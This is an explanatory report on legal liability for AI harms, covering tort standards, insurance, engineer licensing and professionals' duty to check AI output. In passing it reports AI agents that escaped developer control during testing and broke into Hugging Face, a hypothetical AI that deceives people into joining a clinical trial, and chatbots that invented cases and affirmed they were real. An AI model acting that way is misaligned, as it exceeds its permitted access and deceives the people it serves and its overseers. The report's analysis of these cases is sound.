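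Courts would need to define a malfunction. One definition is behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. The other is behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug doesn't meet the first definition, because its advice resembles an honest mistake. It might meet the second, but the developer would point out that it warns users to check medical advice.

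Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. The strength of this evidence depends on how often careful developers' models have the same problem. Suppose careful and careless developers' models each handle half of all conversations. If the careless developers' models encourage suicide 20 times as often, they account for about 95% of such cases (20 out of 21), and an inference of negligence is convincing. If they give wrong doses only 1.25 times as often, they account for about 56% of those cases (1.25 out of 2.25), and the inference is barely better than chance.

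Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a presumption. The developer of the chatbot the man used could not say that it had acted on its own, but could still argue that he should have checked the advice or that the bleed would have happened anyway.

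Suppose the man has shown that the overdose caused his bleed, but nobody can explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. His chances of winning would depend heavily on the rule about who has to prove what.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | He loses unless he finds separate evidence of carelessness |
| Malfunction rule | If the answer counts as a malfunction, a jury may find for him without further evidence |
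| Malfunction rule, stronger version | If it counts as a malfunction, he wins unless the developer proves it was careful |
| EU Product Liability Directive | If the court presumes a defect, he wins unless the developer rebuts the presumption or proves a defence |

### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can sometimes sue without proving that a product injured any particular person. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a whole community. It seeks court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 per proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

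OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, but the state's other main claims are still allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

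The nuisance claim is uncertain because courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. A California appeals court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. The deception claim may be simpler because it depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

### Do presumptions reward weak claims?

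Presumptions may also help people whose claims deserve to fail. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new EU directive to lead to more claims. A developer might also settle a weak claim because disclosure and a trial would cost more, and a presumption increases the amount the claimant can demand.

European courts faced this problem with vaccines. A Frenchman developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, although scientists had not established that the vaccine could cause the disease. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence even without scientific consensus, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* recounts. The court forbade automatic presumptions, but critics feared that judges would blame vaccines for coincidental illnesses. France's highest court rejected the family's claim later that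 year.

The EU directive has similar limits. Technical complexity alone does not trigger a presumption, because the man must also show that a defect or causal link is likely. The presumption against a developer that withholds evidence seems the easiest to defend, since the developer can avoid it by disclosing the evidence. It also gives developers a reason to keep good test records, which may partly offset their fear that those records will help victims in court.

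The case for a presumption is weaker when the developer doesn't understand the model's behaviour either. The usual justification is that the developer has better evidence, but here it may have no evidence to rebut the claim. The rule then works much like strict liability for unexplained errors. Supporters can still argue that the developer chose to sell a product it couldn't explain, and is better placed than its users to pay for research that might explain it.

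The developer would face a different difficulty in rebutting a presumption that the overdose caused the bleed, because the man and his hospital have the medical records. The directive lets a developer that shows a need for evidence ask the court to make the claimant disclose it. The developer could then check whether he had bled before at the normal dose, or was taking another medicine that made bleeding more likely.

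## Who pays when the damage exceeds what a developer owns?

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But a court cannot collect more than the company owns, so the developer can expect to pay only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. If the disaster happens, the victims will bear 95% of the loss even if they win every lawsuit.

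Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages it might owe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) illustrates how large those damages could be with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Why insolvency weakens deterrence

A $1 billion precaution that halves the chance of the disaster reduces expected harm to the public by $5 billion but reduces the developer's expected damages by only $0.25 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. A precaution that limited the harm to $100 billion would save the developer nothing, because damages of that size would still bankrupt it.

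Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer that takes reasonable care may not have to pay anything. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety packages. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, including the price of the package, if a court would treat the advanced package as reasonable care.

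| Safety package | Chance of disaster | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence | Society's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $0.4 billion |

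The developer would choose the basic package under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, so negligence does better here. But the developer would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive package, whatever the court required, because it never faces more than $100 million in expected damages, though Ramakrishnan suggests that negligence would encourage this package too.

### Charging for near misses

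Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk of a disaster too large to compensate when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it tricks people into taking part. Some of them become ill and sue. Their injuries are limited, but the case shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people, and a more capable one might have done far more damage.

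If a disaster would cause harm *H*, and developers can expect *k* near misses for every disaster, punitive damages for each near miss should be *H*/*k*. With 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion disaster, that is $1 billion each. With 20, it is $50 billion, which is everything the developer in the first example owns. If near misses are any rarer, that developer cannot pay enough to cover the risk. Weil accepts this limit and says regulators might then need to approve models before release.

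*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out Weil's formula for one victim's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub>/*E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, which is $10 billion in the first example. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the victim's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the model was likely to cause. *E*<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It equals 1 if halving one risk would halve the other. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average of *E*<sub>P</sub> across all the compensable injuries.

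Suppose the model was likely to cause $500 million of compensable harm, and one patient's injuries come to $1 million. If *E*<sub>P</sub> equals the average, the patient's share is 1/500 of $10 billion, or $20 million. If the precautions would do only half as much as the average to prevent a disaster, the award falls to $10 million.

The last term is there because a developer might otherwise prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making its model any less dangerous. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

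Jurors would also have to estimate *N*, and experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil replies that jurors need only be roughly right, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. But insolvency would make even unbiased mistakes favor developers, because a developer benefits in full when a jury guesses too low but pays no more than it owns when a jury guesses far too high.

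### What the law allows

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that took reasonable care would not owe them even under strict liability. Weil also finds no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to adopt the plan.

A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the Constitution would still limit the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The patient's $20 million would be 20 times the compensation.

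In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI disaster would be outside the lawsuit, so Weil's formula would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

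### How nuclear power handles the problem

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors that could do more damage than the companies could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their liability. Congress later added a system of shared payments.

Each reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, which charged an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor failed. The total is

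$0.5 billion + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge can raise the compensation available for a nuclear accident to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Reactor owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

The reactor owners owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress would decide whether victims got more. In exchange for this limit, owners accept all liability to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

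The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No American nuclear accident has yet required the shared payments.

Critics say the cap is a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and cost the public more than $90 billion. For a similar accident in the United States, the cap would be about $48 billion.

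Supporters reply that the subsidy is tiny. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated in 2008 that the cap was worth about $600,000 per reactor each year, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even if the figure were ten times higher, it would be only about 1%. The estimate depends on engineers' calculations of how often reactors will fail, and severe accidents are too rare to check those calculations. Even if the subsidy is small in an average year, one accident could leave victims or taxpayers with more than $40 billion to pay.

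### A Price-Anderson Act for AI?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI. If a frontier model caused or nearly caused a catastrophe, the developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed cap, even if it had been careful. Developers would have to insure against this liability. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

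If the developer in the first example had to insure itself up to $200 billion, it would expect to pay $2 billion, mostly in premiums, instead of the $0.5 billion it would expect to pay under bankruptcy law. That is still only a fifth of the expected harm.

Weil opposes capping liability. He argues that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, and that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a frontier model. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability at a lower level than a legal cap would. This seems right as long as the legal cap is well above what developers own and somebody will sell the insurance.

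The nuclear industry's shared payments would be harder to copy for AI. The nuclear industry can spread a loss across 95 reactors, but there are only about five frontier AI developers. Each developer would have to contribute $40 billion to raise $200 billion, so one disaster could ruin the whole industry.

Friedman still favours sharing the cost among developers. If one could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. They would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so that it could not take risks at their expense. Each developer would have a reason to watch its rivals, because it might have to pay for the damage they caused.

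Reactor owners inspect each other's plants and share safety advice through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by telling the board about warnings the company had ignored. But utilities have often had local monopolies, whereas AI developers compete directly and would be reluctant to show rivals an unreleased model. They might also fear breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

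Weil would make developers buy insurance before training or releasing an advanced model, and would require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. But he said in the AXRP interview that existing policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths, or 1% of a $1 trillion disaster.

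### What insurers are doing

Insurers are mostly trying to limit their exposure to AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. The next month the newspaper reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

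Ordinary business insurance policies used to contain no terms about AI, so they often covered the harm it caused by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI.

| Verisk clause | What it excludes, if generative AI is involved |
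|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work |

Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By August there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force, and no insurer under full state supervision sold replacement coverage (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

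The exclusions extend the insolvency problem to much smaller companies. Suppose a small firm sells software that drafts discharge letters for hospitals, and its insurance policy contains the CG 35 08 exclusion. If the software gets a dose wrong, the patient may win in court and find that the firm's insurance doesn't cover the claim and the firm can't afford to pay it. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but reactor owners must buy separate cover, while AI companies don't have to.

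Some insurers sell AI cover. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a start-up, which pay out if an AI tool performs worse than expected and causes a loss. Some British insurers now state explicitly that their main business policies cover AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. These products are mainly for businesses that use AI, and they wouldn't pay for a catastrophe.

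### Can insurers price the risk, and would they reduce it?

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and few of those involve AI. AI mistakes can also happen all at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that approves an entire run of defective products, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

Insurers can cover a risk without a long record of losses. Nuclear insurers estimate how a reactor might fail, step by step, and send specialist engineers to inspect it. Insuring a frontier model this way would be harder, because nobody understands how it works as well as engineers understand a reactor. If the chance of a $10 billion claim is 1% a year, the insurer needs at least $100 million in annual premiums to cover the expected loss, but if the chance is 0.1%, the minimum is $10 million. No current test could show which probability is right.

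Insurers could set premiums for everyday risks using records of what AI agents do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) simulated a market in which every customer of an AI product paid the same premium. Low-risk customers left because they were overpaying, which pushed up the price for those who remained. Premiums based on each agent's recorded activity avoided this. In one set of simulations, premiums covered the claims in 4.5% of cases, and adding a charge for extreme losses raised that to 79.8%. Real claims may follow a different pattern.

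Insurers that can price a risk can also reward customers for reducing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to the crash tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, governments can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder. But insurers can check whether a new car design helps because crashes happen every day, and they would have far less evidence about AI catastrophes.

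Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that competing insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. Trout would therefore require insurance only for catastrophes and encourage the main developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned, since it would still bear the whole risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company that might benefit from such a law, though the company did not fund the research.

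Even a good insurer would care only about the losses it had to cover. If it owed at most $10 billion, it would have a strong reason to make a disaster less likely, but no financial reason to care whether the disaster cost $20 billion or $1 trillion. And if the law required insurance that no company would sell, the requirement would in effect ban developers from releasing their models until insurers agreed to offer it.

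## Should the engineers who build AI be licensed professionals?

Companies pay most damages and insurance premiums. *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by Fordham University law professor Sharma, proposes holding individual engineers responsible too. Anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a personal licence and could lose it for bad work, as a doctor can.

Sharma blames much of the harm AI does on engineers' choices about data and testing. Early in the pandemic, companies and researchers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its course. A review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, but some hospitals were already using tools of this kind. Sharma thinks regulators are too slow and have too few experts to set detailed engineering rules, and that courts act only after the harm is done.

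### What a licence would involve

Applicants would have to hold a degree from an accredited university and prove their competence. A federal licensing board of engineers and members of the public would decide which jobs need a licence, for instance whether people who only compile training data need one. The board and professional associations would write binding technical and ethical rules. Anyone could report an engineer, and the board could order retraining, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence.

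Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not need a licence, because they don't sell anything to the public. Sharma compares them to doctors who do laboratory research without treating patients. This distinction is harder to make inside a company that both does research and sells products. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a code that covered only finished products might not have applied to them.

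Licensed engineers would owe a duty to the public as well as to their employers. Sharma models this proposal on the response to the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming a colleague would catch any mistakes. The civil engineers' professional society held that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Similarly, the engineer who gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

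Injured people could also sue engineers for malpractice, as could some people who had lost only money, and a contract could not take that right away. Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. No engineer could pay for a catastrophe, and insurers are already becoming less willing to cover AI, so the threat of losing their licence would probably influence engineers more than the threat of damages.

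### Refusing an employer's order

A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. A licensed AI engineer whose manager wanted to skip the safety checks could likewise reply that approving the release would break the profession's rules. Replacing the engineer would not help the company, since any licensed replacement would face the same penalty for approving it. Sharma gives the example that if the profession decided it was too dangerous to publish the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to publish them.

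A professional code protects an engineer who objects to unsafe work only if its rules are clear. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had resigned from a drug company after objecting to developing a medicine containing saccharin. The court agreed that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but found that the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. An AI oath to "do no harm" would be just as vague. A rule against approving a release before certain tests are complete would protect an engineer much better.

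The Boeing 737 MAX is a discouraging precedent. The engineers who did not tell the FAA about an alarming simulator test depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. AI engineers are in great demand and could find other jobs more easily, but many own shares whose value depends on the next release.

### Customary care and reasonable care

Under the ordinary negligence standard of reasonable care, jurors may consider what other companies usually do, but they can decide that the whole industry is careless. In 1928, two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the judges still held the owners responsible.

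Doctors have traditionally had more protection. Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that under customary care, jurors may ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's accepted practice, not whether that practice is reasonable. Other members of the profession usually have to testify about what the practice is, and a doctor may follow a respected minority. Courts don't always defer to custom, however. In 1974 Washington State's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

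Choi thinks this deference makes sense under three conditions. The work must require judgement because the science is uncertain, bad results must be unavoidable even for competent people, and society must need the service anyway. Surgery meets all three. Some patients die however good the surgeon is, and if jurors blamed the surgeon every time, fewer people would be willing to operate.

AI work clearly meets the second condition, since even a good model makes mistakes. Choi is less sure about the first. Engineers often choose training settings by trial and error, but they also reuse standard software and do a lot of routine work. They can measure a model's mistakes on data kept out of its training, whereas conventional software can fail at any point in its code. Experts might therefore come to agree on what good AI work looks like, and jurors could then apply the ordinary standard of reasonable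 care.

In 2024 Choi also doubted that society needed AI services in the way it needs doctors and lawyers. Choi therefore favoured strict liability for the time being, as courts had applied to aviation in its early years. Hundreds of millions of people now use frontier models, which weakens this argument, though wide use doesn't prove that the services are essential.

Sharma believes that courts will not apply a standard of customary care to AI engineers unless licensing is compulsory. Choi replies that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for applying that standard, because the standard should depend on the work. American courts have tended to take Sharma's view, and have rejected malpractice claims against software engineers partly because the occupation is unlicensed.

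### One release, two standards

Suppose a developer planned eight weeks of tests, but its lead engineer approved the release after three because a rival was about to launch. The engineer skipped the tests on medicine doses, and the model's answers to patients later included doses that were too high.

Under a standard of reasonable care, a jury could compare the cost of waiting with the expected harm it would have prevented. If five more weeks of testing would have cost $20 million and had a 10% chance of preventing $500 million of harm, waiting was worth $50 million, so releasing the model was careless. Under a standard of customary care, the answer depends on what other engineers usually do in that situation.

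| What other engineers do | Reasonable care | Customary care |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all finish the planned tests | Careless | Careless |
| Most finish, but a respected minority releases early | Careless | Not careless |
| Nearly all release early | Careless | Not careless |

Customary care can also be the stricter standard. If waiting would have cost $200 million, a jury might excuse an early release, but an engineer who broke a firm professional rule by releasing early would still lose the case.

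This decision seems a poor candidate for deference, because the engineer needed no special insight to know that the tests were unfinished, and the reason for stopping was commercial. Deciding which tests to plan is a better candidate because, as Choi notes, a model that produces new text each time is difficult to test, and models often do worse in real use than in tests.

### How engineers came to need licences

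Wyoming passed the first American engineering licence law in 1907, after people without engineering training had submitted large numbers of permit applications to the state. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (Luna, 2020) describes how disasters sped up later laws. California began regulating civil engineers after the St. Francis Dam collapsed in 1928 and killed about 400 people. Texas followed in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300.

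Most engineers still don't have a licence. Texas exempted employees of private industry from licensing in 1965 because companies considered the requirement too restrictive, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Nearly every state had a similar exemption by 2001. About 40% of civil engineers were licensed then, compared with 10% of electrical engineers, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM. Many civil engineers work on roads and buildings whose plans a licensed engineer must approve before they go to a state agency.

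The Texas board extended its licences to software engineers in June 1998. In May 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society for computer scientists, called licensing "premature" and said it would not solve the problem of unreliable software. The ACM withdrew from a joint committee that was helping Texas in June 2000, according to Communications of the ACM.

Texas let engineers with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, skip the licensing exams. Even so, only 44 software engineers held a licence in May 2002, according to Communications of the ACM's *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*. Two Rice University professors who had opposed the scheme concluded that it had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They wrote in Communications of the ACM's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that none of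 their students had asked about it.

A national exam for software engineers followed in 2013. Twelve people took it the first time and six passed, according to Communications of the ACM's *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*. By early 2018 it had attracted only 81 candidates in five sittings, and NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, decided to end it after April 2019. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam that included thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which put off many programmers. More importantly, hardly any of them needed the licence, because they worked for companies.

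These attempts show that a licence would do almost nothing if company employees were exempt, since companies build all the frontier models. They are much weaker evidence about a compulsory licence. If a law required a licensed engineer's signature before each release, as states require for many building plans, developers would have to hire people who could sign. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) sees the appeal of Sharma's plan but doubts that it is feasible.

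### Does licensing improve quality?

The evidence from other occupations is mostly unfavourable to licensing. In 2015 the Obama administration reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12.

Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of 464 Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different rules for dentists. Stricter rules did not produce healthier teeth, but they raised prices by about 11%. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests for home repairs on an online platform. In states and trades with stricter licensing, customers received fewer offers and paid more, but were no more satisfied.

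Kleiner and Soltas (2023) studied occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises hourly wages by 15% and reduces employment by 29%.

The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Maternal deaths fell by roughly 7% where licensing was introduced, compared with places that had not yet adopted it.

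Sharma accepts that many licences are hard to justify, noting that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But Sharma argues that critics have not proved their general case against licensing, and that even the harshest of them support licences where customers cannot judge quality. Customers find AI, like midwifery, harder to judge than home repairs. Licensing probably helped mothers by keeping untrained midwives away from births, but frontier developers already hire highly trained people, so a licence might do more good at small companies that sell AI tools to hospitals. At a frontier developer, the main benefit would have to come from the code of conduct, and licensing could cause a shortage of safety researchers.

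### Teams, managers and AI-written code

An ACM task force asked in 2002 who would need a licence in a large software project, which might involve designers, programmers, testers and managers. Sharma proposes making the person who gives final approval responsible for everything. That rule is clear, but one person would have to vouch for the work of hundreds. A company could also choose an approver who rarely says no.

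Another objection is that boards and executives decide what to build and when to release it. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, replies that these leaders lack the expertise to know what is feasible or safe. Hospital boards set budgets, but they cannot carry out a cut that would force doctors to commit malpractice. The comparison is only partly convincing because a hospital needs licensed staff for each patient, every day, so a refusal has immediate effects, while a developer might need one signature every few months.

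AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. An engineer might be able to read 2,000 lines carefully in a day while their AI agents write 40,000. Sharma's rule would make the engineer responsible for all of it after checking 5%. Structural engineers also rely on software and remain responsible for their drawings, but they can check its results against well-understood physics. If approving unread code became common practice among AI engineers, a standard of customary care would excuse them all. The profession's rules would therefore have to specify what an engineer must check personally, such as changes to the systems that monitor the agents.

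### Would a young profession write lax rules?

Choi doubts that an occupation should govern itself when many of its leaders believe self-governance cannot work. Sharma sees the lack of agreed standards as a reason to start licensing, because having to write rules would make the field mature. The ACM's governing council rejected a similar argument about software, judging that the possible harm of licensing outweighed the good, according to Communications of the ACM.

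Sharma wants detailed rules like the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare, a very long time in AI. Simple minimum rules could be written sooner, but engineers at competing companies would have an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

Self-governing professions can be lenient with their own members and hard on outsiders. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards have too little money and staff to monitor doctors properly. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to the board. Sharma would fund the AI board generously, give it equal numbers of practising and non-practising members, and let a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission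 enforce the rules.

That last safeguard matters most, because the accounting profession shows what can happen without it. American accountants had licences, exams and a code of ethics when Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. The next year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of listed companies under an outside overseer and made chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

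### Making executives answer instead

US food and drug law goes further, because an executive can be guilty without intending any harm. In the early 1970s inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, said he had told subordinates to deal with the problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. He was fined only $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

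A rule like this would suit AI because executives control release dates and safety budgets, and they remain in charge however much of the code AI writes. It would also cover few people, so it would not create a shortage of engineers. An executive could not avoid responsibility by choosing a compliant engineer to sign.

But executives depend on what their staff tell them, and a licensed engineer with a duty to report problems might tell them more. A law could require the engineer to sign for the tests and the executive to sign for the decision to release. Only a few senior engineers at each company would need licences, which would avoid much of the cost of Sharma's plan.

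Britain has tried something similar with banks. Since 2016 each bank has had to name the senior manager responsible for each part of its business, and regulators can punish managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Parliament planned to presume senior managers responsible unless they proved they had taken such steps, but it dropped the presumption before the rules took effect. Applying that presumption to AI executives would help regulators when a company's records are thin, but it would also put at risk executives who made careful decisions and kept poor notes.

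## Who answers when AI does the work of doctors and lawyers?

Most engineers who build AI have no professional licence, but many people who use it at work do. A doctor or lawyer who relies on a chatbot is responsible for the result, and may be successfully sued or lose their career if it is wrong. When patients or clients consult the AI themselves, no licensed person has checked what it tells them. States have begun to apply their old laws against unlicensed practice to the companies that run these chatbots.

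### The duty to check

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association explained how its model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, apply to generative AI. Lawyers need not be experts in the technology, but they must understand a tool's limits well enough to use it competently. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts need not reread every contract it summarises, but a lawyer who files a brief must make sure that the cases in it exist. Managers must train their staff and set rules for them. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type.

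Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent checking a draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. Careful checking therefore costs that lawyer nothing, while a lawyer on a fixed fee has more reason to skimp on it.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued similar guidance in 2024. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to explain why, and simply carrying it out may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should record why. State boards don't have to adopt the guidance, but it suggests what they might ask when a patient complains.

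Checking an AI's work is much easier in law than in medicine. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a case the AI cited exists, but a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan may have to wait months to learn whether it was right.

### Invented cases

Even so, many lawyers don't check. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. The other had signed the brief without looking anything up.

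Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with material AI invented. By April 2026 it held more than 1,200 cases. Many of the offenders were representing themselves and had no law licence that could be revoked.

Judges have become less patient with AI errors in court filings. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. He wrote that their brief had almost persuaded him until he looked for the cases it cited. That July a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring anybody. She removed three lawyers from a prison case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

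An invented case, like the barrel of flour that fell from the warehouse window, is evidence of carelessness by itself. Nobody has to investigate how the lawyer worked, because anyone who looked the case up would have found that it didn't exist. Subtler errors are harder to catch. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools that legal publishers had built to avoid invented sources. The tools still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, often by citing a real case for something it did not decide. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists would miss this kind of mistake. The tools tested were 2024 products, and newer ones are probably better.

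### How jurors judge doctors

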